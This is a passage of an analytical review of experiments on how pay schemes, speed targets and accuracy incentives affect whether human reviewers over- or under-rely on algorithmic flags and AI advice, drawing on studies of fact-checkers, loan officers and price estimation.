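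In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. The researchers did find a difference afterwards between pilots who felt accountable of their own accord and those who didn't. But that comparison can't show the effect of accountability, because a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments.

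Professional pilots may already feel responsible for a flight, in which case reminding them of that responsibility adds little. If so, accountability would help most with reviewers who feel that their decisions don't matter to anyone. None of these studies compared accountability with a bonus, so they don't show which would work better.

### Fact-checkers who used the algorithm too little

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, latest version August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people recruited online to judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate judgements improved their odds in a lottery for $20.

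In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. With each statement, they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often the statements were true, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

They used the answers to estimate a curve, V(x), the share of correct decisions people make when they see the probability x. The algorithm alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide where V(x) is higher than that, and the algorithm should decide where it is lower. The researchers call the curve a *sufficient statistic* because, on their assumptions, it is all a designer needs to know about people to choose the best arrangement. The main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability shown. In a second stage, new participants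 judged 40 statements each under five arrangements, and the curve predicted accuracy under each arrangement to within 1.6 percentage points.

Participants put in less effort when they saw the AI's prediction. They used outside sources on 63% of statements with the prediction and 69% without it, and spent 44.6 seconds on each statement instead of 48.3. Effort fell most when the AI was confident. In the first stage, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement marked as certainly true than on one marked 50%.

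Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with a fall in effort of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment. That figure matches the difference in effort between people using his two imperfect algorithms (19 seconds against 30). Compared with having no algorithm, effort fell by about 7%, which could have been chance, so the two experiments agree more than the contrast suggests.

Participants' reduced effort did little harm to their accuracy. They were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's prediction and 68.9% without it. More informative predictions also raised accuracy, without the dip in Dell'Acqua's model. One likely reason is that participants in this task often failed to find the truth even when they checked, so skipping the check did less harm.

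The bigger problem was under-reliance. When the second-stage participants saw a probability of 81%, they were right 78% of the time, but always answering "true" would have made them right 81% of the time. At 24%, they were right 73% of the time, but could have reached 76% by always answering "false". They were more accurate than the AI alone only when the AI's prediction was uncertain. At 50%, where the AI was no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time.

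Agarwal and colleagues trace this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Removing overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight participants gave the AI would have added only 0.1. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study found that radiologists gave AI too little weight but were not overconfident.

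Under-reliance loses more accuracy as the algorithm improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, would classify 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access, but that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw its predictions and made every decision. This projection is based on how people responded to GPT-4o's predictions in 2024, and it holds their pay constant. People might defer more to a model they knew was much better. The researchers leave the question of how to choose the pay and the display together to future research.

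### Why participants' pay still matters

These experiments can't show what a different pay scheme would have done, but their pay terms affect how to read the results. The stake per decision varied widely:

| Experiment | Participants | Pay | Value of one more right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students | Course credit | Nothing |
| Dell’Acqua | Recruiters | Hourly rate and accuracy bonus | About 63 cents, if the bonus rose evenly |
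| Agarwal and colleagues | Online participants | Payment per correct answer and lottery | 35 cents and better odds of $20 |

Kaur and colleagues found similar variety in the 97 studies they reviewed. Many mentioned no bonus, and eight did not mention pay at all. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts, and only 12 of the papers discussed how incentives might have affected their results. The few studies that varied pay on purpose had mixed results. One found an effect on over-reliance, while another, which used a different task, found that the amount at stake did not affect trust in the model.

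Bonuses that reward accuracy can put very different amounts at stake on each decision. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of decisions right. A participant heading for 90% could have accepted several flags without reading them and still earned the bonus, while one close to 65% could have lost the $5 on a single mistake. Another study picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct. Over 20 predictions, each correct one would be worth an average of 5 cents.

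Participants' beliefs about their pay also matter. In one study, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus for thoroughness, then paid it to everyone. Participants had a reason to compete while they worked, even though their final pay was equal.

Kaur and colleagues don't compare rates of over-reliance between studies, but their findings are a good reason to consider pay when doing so. Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and the recruiters with the 85% algorithm followed roughly half of the wrong recommendations. The students had no money at stake, and their task, their algorithm and the effort of checking were also different, so the gap doesn't show that professionals are more careful than students.

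Comparisons within one experiment are safer because every group has the same pay terms, though the size of an effect may still depend on those terms. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive when they work with a good algorithm. His recruiters all had the same bonus, so his experiment can't show whether a bigger bonus would have closed the gap between the two algorithms.

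## Pay per item and volume targets

Under a piece rate, checking a flag costs a reviewer money as well as effort, because they could have spent the time on the next item. In the accept-or-check model, the effort of each check had a fixed price, such as 1p. A piece rate adds the pay the reviewer could have earned in that time, which can make the total cost many times higher.

### What a check costs in lost pay

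Suppose a reviewer earns 10p for every item they decide, right or wrong. Accepting a flag takes 10 seconds, and checking it before deciding takes 40 seconds in all. A reviewer who accepts every flag decides 360 items an hour and earns £36, while one who checks every flag decides 90 and earns £9. Each check takes an extra 30 seconds, in which the reviewer could have earned 30p by accepting three more flags.

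Suppose also that accepted items turn out wrong 10% of the time and checked items 2%. The reviewer who never checks makes 36 errors an hour, against 1.8 for the one who always does, and still earns four times as much. To change that, the employer has to make errors expensive. If each error costs the reviewer an average of F pence, their hourly earnings in pence are:

accepting: 360 × (10 − 0.10 × F) = 3,600 − 36 × F

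checking: 90 × (10 − 0.02 × F) = 900 − 1.8 × F

Checking pays better when 34.2 × F is more than 2,700, so the expected penalty has to exceed about 79p per error.

The deduction itself has to be much larger, because most errors go unnoticed. If auditors examine 5% of decisions and catch every error among them, the reviewer pays for only one error in twenty. The deduction for each error they find then has to be about £15.80, or 158 times the pay for the item.

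The same steps work for any piece rate *p*. If accepting takes a time *tA* and leads to errors at a rate *eA*, and checking takes *tC* and leads to errors at a rate *eC*, checking pays better when:

F > p × (tC − tA) ÷ (tC × eA − tA × eC)

The penalty has to rise in proportion to the piece rate. At 20p an item, it would need to exceed £1.58. An employer who raises the piece rate in the hope of better work but leaves the penalty unchanged makes skipping checks more profitable.

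The penalty also has to rise as the algorithm improves, because each check then prevents fewer errors:

| Share of accepted items that are wrong | Expected penalty needed per error | Deduction needed if auditors examine 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25p | £5.08 |
| 10% | 79p | £15.79 |
| 4% | £2.14 | £42.86 |

Penalties also reduce the pay of careful reviewers, who still make some errors. At 79p per error, someone who checks every flag takes home about £7.58 an hour instead of £9, the same as someone who checks none, whose pay falls from £36. For careful reviewers to take home £12 an hour, the employer has to pay about 16p an item. The expected penalty per error then has to be at least £1.25, so if audits cover 5% of items, the employer has to deduct at least £25 for each error they find.

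Even then, the reviewer may not check properly. Suppose a quick look takes 15 seconds and leaves 5% of items wrong. By the same formula, the reviewer does better with a quick look than with blind acceptance once the expected penalty passes 50p, and better with a full check than with a quick look only above £1.47. At £1, the reviewer would therefore take a quick look rather than check fully.

All of this assumes that another item is always waiting. If the queue holds only 90 items, both reviewers earn £9, and the one who accepts every flag merely finishes 45 minutes earlier. Checking still takes up a reviewer's free time, but how much that matters depends on what else the reviewer could do with that time.

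### How much faster people work under a piece rate

The effect of a piece rate looks overwhelming in the example because the quickest way to work is four times as fast as the careful way. Without such a shortcut, the effect can be small. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, measured the effect of a piece rate in a field experiment with 3,030 workers on Prolific, an online platform for short jobs. The workers typed out handwritten text for five minutes and learned only afterwards that they were in an experiment. No algorithm was involved, so the results apply to reviewers only by analogy.

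Slow typists have good reason to prefer hourly pay, so comparing people who choose it with people who choose a piece rate would be misleading. Herbst therefore randomised the offers. One group could work only for a piece rate of 3 cents per correctly typed sentence. Everyone else could choose between that rate and a fixed payment, which ranged from $1.20 to $21 an hour depending on their group. All of them also received $1 for taking the job.

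More people took the fixed offer when it was more generous, and the group as a whole produced less. The piece-rate-only group produced $8.12 of output an hour, valued at 3 cents a sentence. Groups with offers of $10.80 or more produced $7.77, and roughly three quarters of their members had accepted. That 35-cent difference works out to nearly 50 cents for each person who switched. Herbst's full estimate is 51 cents, or 6.4% of average output.

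The differences between the people who chose each kind of pay were much larger. Among people offered $3 an hour or less, those who turned the offer down produced $8.53 an hour. Those who accepted, and whose pay Herbst then unexpectedly raised to $21, produced $5.65. A company comparing its salaried and piece-rate reviewers could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of pay.

The surprise pay rises had no detectable effect on output. They were unconditional, so they raised earnings without changing what people would gain by typing faster.

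The 6.4% figure should be applied to reviewers with caution, for two reasons. First, the hourly workers still had a reason to work, because clients on Prolific can reject poor work, and the worker then loses the payment and has a worse record. Second, the figure measures speed, because Herbst counted every completed sentence as output, including those with mistakes. On average, about four of the 22 sentences each person completed contained a mistake. The piece rate, however, was paid for correct sentences, so it was closer to accuracy pay than to the 10p in the example.

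Typists can work faster or less accurately, but they also have to type every sentence, while reviewers can finish a decision with one click by accepting the flag. A piece rate could therefore speed reviewers up by far more than 6%, with more harm to quality. Economists have compared the quality of work under piece rates and flat wages in other jobs, and found no difference in some and a clear trade-off in others.

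### Loan officers who earn more by saying yes

Loan officers' work is closer to a reviewer's, since they read a file and decide yes or no. Banks often pay them by the number or value of loans they approve, so an officer who reads a file carefully and turns it down earns nothing for it. A piece rate would pay the same for either decision. For people reviewing flags, the nearest equivalent to this kind of loan officer pay would be a payment for each post removed or claim denied.

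In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) tested this kind of pay on 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who typically had ten years' experience. The officers judged real applications for small business loans that a bank had already processed, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Each session had six files: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one that the bank had rejected.

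The schemes differed in what an approval or a rejection earned:

- In the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that went bad, and 10 rupees for declining. An officer who cared only about the money would approve any loan with a better than even chance of repayment.
- A second scheme paid for approving good loans and deducted money for bad ones.
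- A third paid for every approval, whatever happened to the loan. An officer who cared only about the money would approve everything without reading it.

Officers paid for every approval made more loans, and those loans were worse. Profit per loan was up to 5% of the median loan size, or about $320, below the baseline. The scheme with deductions raised profit per loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, or about $220, and reduced the number of loans only slightly.

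Cole and colleagues also measured effort directly. In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees to open each further section of a file, out of money they could otherwise keep. Officers put in less screening effort on average when their pay depended only on volume, and more under the scheme with deductions. Even when paid only for volume, they did not approve every loan, which Cole and colleagues attribute to concern for their careers or reputations. That concern is probably stronger in a real bank, where a bad loan stays on an officer's record.

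For anyone who monitors reviewers, the most worrying result is that paying officers for approvals also skewed their assessments of applicants. Before each decision, officers scored the applicant's credit risk on 15 criteria. The researchers told them that these scores didn't affect their pay and that nobody running the sessions would look at them. Officers paid for approvals still scored applicants up to 0.3 standard deviations too favourably, whether the loan was good or bad. They may have come to believe the higher scores, or they may have filled in the form to match a decision they had already made. Either way, a bank that relied on the scores could conclude that its worst lending was its safest. A reviewer's stated confidence in a decision could be unreliable for the same reason.

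The experiment shows what happens when one answer pays better than the other, but it doesn't test time pressure. Officers had about an hour for six files and could not earn more by taking on extra ones. They also worked out the risk scores themselves, without an algorithm.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) found the same pattern at a real bank that switched its loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Officers approved 31% more applications, loans were 15% larger, and defaults rose by 28%. About a tenth of the loans made under the new scheme probably lost the bank money. These figures come from the first version of the paper, which they later revised as *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*.

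They also found that under volume pay, the officers' recommendations had more influence on whether the bank approved a loan but contained no more information about whether it would be repaid. Bad loans were also more common at the end of the month. An employer that samples its reviewers' decisions evenly through the month could underestimate the damage done in the last few days.

A penalty for bad loans may help, though officers don't always respond by reading applications more closely. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) describes an international bank that rewarded volume and penalised poor performance. Officers in danger of losing their bonus did more to find new customers and monitor existing borrowers. Someone who reviews flags usually can't do either, and has no way to make up for a bad decision.

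### Officers who changed what the algorithm saw

A bank could try to remove the problem by letting an algorithm decide. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) analysed 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Of these lending studies, this one has the closest match to a flag, because an algorithm rated each application and rejected those below a cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection.

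The officers did control what went into the algorithm. They typed in the customer's income, costs, assets and debts, then asked for a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the algorithm rejected the application, they could change the figures and ask again.

Their pay gave them a clear reason to do so. On top of a fixed salary, officers could earn a bonus of up to 25%, which depended on the number and terms of the loans they made, not on whether customers repaid. Raising the rating by one point also increased the officer's fee, but getting a loan accepted was worth about 20 times as much, so most of the gain came from moving an application across the cut-off.

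In one example from May 2009, a customer with debts of €23,000 and an income of €1,900 a month applied for €4,000. The application was rated 12, which failed the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the recorded income to €1,950 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then rejected the loan by hand and corrected the debts to €19,000, so the rating failed the cut-off again. The officer then put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

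Officers across the bank requested an average of 1.83 ratings per application, but they requested more when the first rating just missed the cut-off. In 2008, when the algorithm accepted ratings of 14 or better, applications first rated 14 averaged 2.09 attempts and those first rated 15 averaged 3.23. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 without changing the bonus, and the jump moved to the new cut-off, with an average of 1.93 attempts at 11 and 2.76 at 12. If officers had only been fixing typing errors, there would be no obvious reason for the jump to move with the cut-off.

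Default rates are stronger evidence that the changes were not honest corrections. Among loans accepted right at the new cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. At the old cut-off, the figures were 12.2% and 7.1%. Default rates barely differed by number of attempts among loans two points better than the cut-off, where officers had little to gain from a retry. Defaults were also more common when officers made their changes quickly, and when they reduced a customer's debts or costs. Such reductions are easier to falsify than extra income, which needs a supporting document.

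Berg and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts was associated with a 12% to 16% rise in the default rate. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), puts the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of return on equity. They also found that manipulation was widespread and officers with low sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

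The bank's ordinary records kept only the last rating, so every loan that went through appeared to have the algorithm's approval, and the measured rate of agreement with the algorithm would have been 100%. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier attempts only because one risk-management system had stored them, generally without the officers' knowledge.

The same thing could happen wherever reviewers supply some of the facts that an algorithm uses. A claims handler who chooses the code for an injury, or a moderator who picks the category of a post before the software scores it, can get the flag they want and then uphold it. Banning overrides gives them more reason to do this. An employer can at least record every change and every score. The bank's history suggests checking cases just above a cut-off first.

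Every officer in the data worked under volume pay, so Berg and colleagues could not compare them with officers on a salary. They can show that officers manipulated the ratings where they stood to gain from it, but not how much of the manipulation would have stopped without the bonus, because the bank was also putting pressure on its staff in other ways.

### Volume targets without volume pay

The bank that Berg and colleagues studied ranked its officers by performance at least once a week. It also kept each officer's target the same after January 2009, even though far fewer customers could then meet the cut-off. An officer who changed a customer's debts may have wanted the fee or to stay off the bottom of the ranking.

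Employers can put the same pressure on reviewers with fixed pay by setting a speed target and disciplining those who miss it. Suppose a manager requires the reviewer who needs 10 seconds to accept a flag and 40 to check it to average 20 seconds an item. The reviewer can then check one flag in three. If they pick those flags at random, 7.3% of their decisions will be wrong.

If the manager also requires 95% accuracy, a reviewer who picks flags at random would have to check five in every eight, at an average of nearly 29 seconds an item. The reviewer can't meet both targets by checking at random, however hard they work, but could if they knew which flags to doubt. If four fifths of the wrong flags were in the most doubtful third, checking only that third would cut errors to 2.7% and keep the average at 20 seconds. How much a speed target harms accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether the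 algorithm or the reviewer's experience can identify the doubtful cases.

A target for agreement with the algorithm is worse, because it counts a correct override as a failure. A reviewer who upheld every flag without reading the items would meet a 90% agreement target, but Reviewer A in the first section, who upheld 80% of flags and was right on 92% of them, would miss it.

Contracts between companies can produce targets like these even where no reviewer earns a piece rate. Suppose a platform pays a contractor 10p an item, and the contractor pays its reviewers £12 an hour. A flag that a reviewer accepts in 10 seconds costs the contractor 3.3p in wages, leaving 6.7p. A flag that takes 40 seconds to check costs 13.3p, so the contractor loses 3.3p on it. The contractor breaks even at an average of 30 seconds. The reviewers have no money at stake in any single decision, so looking only at how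 they are paid would miss the contractor's incentive to hurry them.

Some contracts reward one decision over the other. Medicare's WISeR model pays contractors according to the spending they avert, so a refusal can earn money and an approval can't, the reverse of the loan officers' bonus. The payment goes to the company, though, which could still pay its reviewers a salary that doesn't depend on what they decide. Whether the contract affects their decisions would then depend on the targets the company sets and on what happens to reviewers who approve too much.

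## Pay for accuracy

Reviewers who are paid for accuracy earn the most when their reliance on flags is calibrated, as long as they all decide the same number of items. Experiments have had mixed results on whether money improves calibration. In two older experiments, people with money at stake followed a good rule less often and did worse than people with no money at stake. In a much larger recent experiment, people with money at stake relied more on the algorithm.

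### Estimating the price of a flat

Greiner and colleagues published the recent experiment in *Management Science* in January 2026. They asked 1,489 people to estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb flats in Vienna. For each flat, participants saw a photo, a description, the average review scores and a map. The participants' average age was about 25, and just over half had a university degree.

The researchers divided the participants into nine groups of between 142 and 186 people. A third of the participants had fixed pay, a third had accuracy pay (which Greiner and colleagues call performance pay), and a third competed in a tournament. Within each pay scheme, one group worked without advice and one received an estimate from an AI. The third group also received an estimate, but was told that it drew on five people who knew the Vienna housing market as well as on the AI. Participants with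 advice made a first estimate alone, then saw the advice and gave a final one.

The AI was a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Greiner and colleagues trained it on 5,426 Vienna listings, using facts such as the district, the number of beds and the average rating. It did not use the photo or the written description, so participants had information that it lacked.

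Both accuracy pay and the tournament raised the weight of advice. These are the changes compared with fixed pay:

| | Accuracy pay, plain AI | Tournament, plain AI | Accuracy pay, AI with human expertise | Tournament, AI with human expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flat | +0.14 | +0.05 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Flats 2 to 5 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Flats 6 to 10 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

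With plain AI advice, every change is statistically significant except the tournament's effect on the first flat. The figures for advice with human expertise are less certain because each combines two estimates. A rise of 0.09 is modest. For example, someone who starts at 60, sees advice of 100 and would have revised their estimate to 80 now revises it to about 84.

Accuracy pay looks better than the tournament in the table, but this depends on limiting each weight to between 0 and 1. When Greiner and colleagues also counted people who overshot the advice or moved away from it, each scheme raised the weight on plain AI advice by 0.11. The tournament result is more surprising, because a competitor can't get ahead by following advice that everyone else follows too.

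Mentioning human expertise made a difference mainly under fixed pay, where it raised the weight of advice by 0.09 on the first flat and by about 0.05 on later ones. Under accuracy pay, the effect was never more than 0.02 in either direction. In a follow-up survey, 1,516 people each read one of six accounts of how the experts and the AI had worked together. All six groups rated the advice's credibility at about 6 out of 10. An employer that already pays for accuracy would therefore probably gain little by telling reviewers about the human experts behind its flags.

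### Where the extra time went

Participants spent about five seconds longer per flat under accuracy pay or a tournament than under fixed pay. The difference was about 15 seconds on the first flat and 3 or 4 seconds on the last five.

They spent nearly all of this extra time on the first estimate, before they saw any advice. Among people who got plain AI advice, accuracy pay added 6.4 seconds to the first estimate and 0.9 seconds to the final one, and the second increase could easily be due to chance. So accuracy pay did not make people study the algorithm's estimate for longer before deciding how far to follow it.

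Accuracy pay did offset one drawback of giving people advice. Under fixed pay, participants who knew that advice was coming spent about six seconds less on their first estimate than those who would get none. Accuracy pay and tournaments restored about five of those seconds. This is some evidence for Dell'Acqua's suggestion that stronger incentives might keep people attentive.

The extra time mostly did not make the first estimates more accurate. With plain AI advice, the average error in the first estimate was $0.60 lower under accuracy pay and $0.66 higher under the tournament, but both differences could easily be due to chance. (The errors are presumably in dollars, like the listing prices in the paper.) Only the group that received accuracy pay and advice described as including human expertise made significantly better first estimates.

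Accuracy pay and the tournament also made the task less pleasant for people who worked without advice. They rated their enjoyment at about 7.7 under fixed pay, 0.6 points lower under accuracy pay and 0.9 points lower in the tournament. With AI advice, the tournament did not reduce enjoyment. Enjoyment may affect how well pay works, since Holstein and colleagues cite research in which the effect of money on effort depended on workers' interest in the task. They add that researchers have barely studied this effect when people make decisions with an AI.

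### Why more reliance hardly reduced errors

Greiner and colleagues' claims about accuracy have changed. An early abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, claimed that financial incentives improved performance both with and without advice. The abstract of the January 2024 working paper claimed only that incentives increased effort and reliance. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which the journal's editors wrote for the issue containing the experiment, says that reliance rose "without reducing performance".

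The estimates support the later, more cautious versions. Across all participants, accuracy pay reduced the average error by about $1.70 on the first flat and $2.10 on the next four, but did not reduce it on the last five. None of these changes was significant. The tournament significantly reduced errors on flats 2 to 5, by $4.20, but mainly among people without advice, whose errors fell by about $10. Errors on those flats hardly changed for people with plain AI advice.

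The weight of advice seems to have risen too little to make final errors much smaller. In one of the researchers' regressions, final errors were about $3.30 smaller at a weight of 1 than at a weight of 0. At that rate, a rise of 0.09 would reduce the error by only about 30 cents a flat. Their estimates of the effect of accuracy pay on people with advice had a standard error of about 50 cents, so a reduction that small would not have been distinguishable from chance.

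However, the full benefit of adopting the advice must be more than $3.30, because just having the advice cut errors by about $18 on the first flat and $24 on later ones, even though people only partly followed it.

The regression understates the benefit of following the advice because people whose first guesses were already close had less need to move. Suppose a flat costs $105 and the AI estimates $100. One participant starts at $98 and ignores the advice, so their weight is 0 and their final error is $7. Another starts at $40 and moves 80% of the way to the AI's estimate, reaching $88, which leaves an error of $17. The second participant has the higher weight and the larger final error, even though following the advice reduced their error by $48. The difference in error between people with high and low weights therefore partly reflects how good their first guesses were.

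Greiner and colleagues ran simulations that deal with this better. In one, they kept everyone's first estimate but gave each participant the average weight their group put on the advice. With plain AI advice, accuracy pay then reduced the final error by $1.46 (statistically significant) and the tournament reduced it by $0.55 (not significant). Some of the $1.46 came from slightly better first estimates, so the extra reliance probably reduced the error by about a dollar per flat. That is several times the 30 cents from the simple calculation, but much less than the $24 reduction from having the algorithm at all.

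They conclude that variation between participants may have hidden the benefit in the real results. Alternatively, people may have followed the advice more on flats where it made little difference because their own estimate was already close to it. An average weight can't show on which flats people relied more on the advice.

### An algorithm that deserved almost complete reliance

The experiment also shows how far people should have followed the algorithm. Greiner and colleagues calculated which combination of the AI's estimate and the participant's first estimate best predicted the true price. With plain AI advice, the coefficient was 0.85 for the AI's estimate and 0.05 for the participant's. These coefficients imply an ideal weight of advice of about 0.94 (0.85 ÷ 0.90), even though only the participants had seen the photos and descriptions.

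After the experiment, however, participants with fixed pay and plain AI advice rated their own use of the algorithm at about 47, apparently out of 100, and their use of the information in the listings at about 82. Accuracy pay and the tournament each raised reported use of the algorithm by about 8 points and barely changed reported use of the listings.

More reliance was therefore an improvement in this task, so the experiment is evidence that pay can reduce under-reliance. It does not test over-reliance, because hardly anyone could have followed this algorithm too closely. With a worse algorithm, the same increase in reliance could make estimates less accurate. Suppose the true price is $100, a participant's first estimate is $90 and the AI's estimate is $150. Raising the weight on the AI's estimate from 0.5 to 0.59 moves the final estimate from $120 to about $125, which increases the error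 from $20 to about $25.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. Participants tended to mix their own forecast with the algorithm's in constant proportions, regardless of how valuable their private information was. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when that information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced these errors. If reviewers behave the same way, pay that makes them rely more on the algorithm on average will also make them rely more on it when it is wrong.

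The result is also hard to translate into yes-or-no flags, where a reviewer can't move 9% further towards the algorithm. If each reviewer goes with whichever source they trust more, a reviewer whose trust in the algorithm rises from 0.30 to 0.39 makes the same decision as before, while one whose trust rises from 0.45 to 0.54 switches. The effect on the share of flags upheld therefore depends on how many reviewers started just below 0.5.

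Kaur and colleagues warn researchers that people rewarded for overall accuracy may still rely too much on the AI. An accuracy bonus could even encourage this, as it could for Reviewer B in the first section. B got 68 of 100 decisions right but would have got 80 right by upholding every flag. At $1 per correct decision, B could earn $12 more by upholding every flag without reading the items. The employer would also get 12 more correct decisions, but every error the algorithm made would go through. Reviewer A, who got 92 right, would lose $12 by doing the same.

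### When pay led people away from a good rule

The best-known evidence that paying for accuracy can backfire comes from Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986). *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes the design. Participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which had won honours. In one condition, they had a simple formula that made this prediction from the grades and was right 70% of the time. The researchers told them how accurate it was and warned them that it would be difficult to beat.

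Participants without a financial incentive generally used the formula and got 66% of their predictions right. Those who could earn 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Using the formula for all 20 students would have given 14 correct predictions (70%) on average.

These figures also suggest roughly how often people overrode the formula. A random override is wrong 70% of the time and right 30%, so each one loses an average of 0.4 correct predictions. If participants' overrides were no better than random, those without an incentive overrode the formula on about 10% of students and those with one on about 18%. Both groups therefore relied on it too little, and the incentive made this worse. The sums were tiny. If the 10 cents was for a correct prediction, overriding the formula cost the typical participant with an incentive about 14 cents.

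Ashton (1990) found the same thing in a similar experiment on predicting bond ratings, according to Camerer and Hogarth. The subtitle of Ashton's paper, *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, refers to the "paradoxical effects" of incentives, feedback and justification, so money may be only one of several pressures that can lead people away from a good rule.

Camerer and Hogarth link both results to a much larger body of research in which experts in law, medicine and other fields predict less accurately than simple formulas. Applying a formula takes little effort, but people who try harder add their own judgement to it or ignore it, and often do worse.

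### Harsh scoring and the search for something better

Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, studied a different way for incentives to fail. In five experiments, they had people learn a task from scores alone. On each trial, participants saw one number and chose another, then received points. The researchers did not explain how they calculated the points, which followed this formula:

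points = 500 − a × (choice − correct value)²

The number *a* sets how heavily the scoring penalizes errors. A participant whose choice is 50 away from the correct value earns 475 points when *a* is 0.01 and loses 750 when *a* is 0.5. To compare participants under different scoring, Hogarth and colleagues measured performance separately, as 500 minus the distance between the choice and the correct value.

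People learned best when scoring was moderately harsh. Money improved performance when scoring was lenient, but not when it was harsh. In the first experiment, participants with incentives earned a reward only if their average score was above zero, so the reward differed sharply between good and bad performance. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used an incentive scheme with a less sharp difference.

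Their explanation is that harsh scoring has two effects. It gives people more information about which choices work, but it also makes most of their scores look like failures, so they keep changing their approach. They express average performance as k × (b × a^λ − c × a), where *k* is a constant and λ is between 0 and 1. The first term is the benefit from learning and the second is the harm from constant switching. Money raises *b* to *b′* and *c* to *c′*, so it makes both effects stronger. It improves performance only when:

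a^(1−λ) < (b′ − b) ÷ (c′ − c)

For example, suppose λ is 0.5, and money raises *b* by 0.2 and *c* by 0.4. Money then helps when *a* is below 0.25 and hurts when *a* is higher. With lenient scoring, people see that their approach is working and money makes them apply it more consistently, but with harsh scoring, money makes them search harder for alternatives, most of which are worse.

These experiments did not involve an algorithm, but a reviewer who follows an imperfect one may face the same problem. If a flag is right 70% of the time and the employer treats each error severely, the reviewer may stop following the flag before finding out that their own judgement is wrong more often.

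### How unusual these results are

Camerer and Hogarth compared 74 studies in which people earned different amounts for good performance. The most common result was that money made no difference to average performance. It helped most on tasks where more effort improves results, such as memory or clerical work. It hurt performance only on tasks that involved judgements or decisions, as reviewers' work does.

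Libby and Lipe (1992) found that paying people for accuracy made them work harder, but the extra effort helped much more with recall than with recognition. They showed participants a list of 28 checks that accountants might look for when auditing a company. Some participants received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they got right, with an extra $5 for the top five. Those with the incentive worked about three minutes longer. They recalled an average of 12.0 items from memory, compared with 9.8 for the flat-pay group. When participants had to recognise the items on a new list, the averages were 16.3 and 15.8.

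Introducing a small amount of performance pay changed behaviour more often than increasing it from a small amount to a large one. This fits the accept-or-check model, in which a small stake can raise the threshold for accepting a flag almost as much as a much larger one.

Camerer and Hogarth chose many of the studies because they happened to know of them, and they invite readers to treat the paper as an informed essay. They also say that many of the findings of harm are likely to be controversial, often because of problems with method, and suggest that researchers try to replicate them first.

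### Why the experiments disagree

One possible explanation is overconfidence. Participants in Arkes and colleagues' study knew that the formula was right 70% of the time, so those who departed from it to earn more must have thought they could do better. In the accept-or-check model, a higher stake makes such people override more often.

Greiner and colleagues' data partly test whether overconfidence weakens the response to pay. The researchers classed 641 of the 989 participants who received advice as overconfident. With plain AI advice, accuracy pay raised the weight of advice by 0.08 among these participants and by 0.15 among the rest. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance, and the tournament shows no such pattern. More importantly, the overconfident participants also relied more on the algorithm when money was at stake, so overconfidence did not reverse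 the response to pay here. This may be because people can overrate themselves and still believe that an algorithm is better.

Feedback is another possible explanation. Hogarth and colleagues discuss the experiment by Arkes and colleagues among studies in which people received feedback after their decisions. Someone who used the formula on all 20 students would have expected to be wrong about six times, and each error could have been a reason to try something else.

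But feedback can also lead people to rely on an algorithm more. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* cites a 2021 study by Filiz and colleagues in which people worked on a series of similar tasks with money at stake and regular feedback. They became better at judging the limits of their own abilities and used an algorithm more often. Feedback may have different effects because people who always follow the algorithm see only its mistakes, while people who first decide alone can see that they make more mistakes than it does.

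The form of the reward may also matter. In *The paradoxical effects of feedback and reward on decision performance*, Chan, Sutton and Yao (2009) gave people written feedback from a computerised decision aid and compared rewards for doing the task with rewards for doing it well. Their results differed from those of an earlier study of spoken feedback and motivation, and they could not fully explain why.

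A third explanation is that effort is harmful when it can't improve accuracy. Effort did little to improve accuracy in either experiment, since Greiner and colleagues' participants also worked longer without making better first estimates. But they relied more on the algorithm, so wasted effort alone can't explain why participants in the earlier experiment abandoned the formula.

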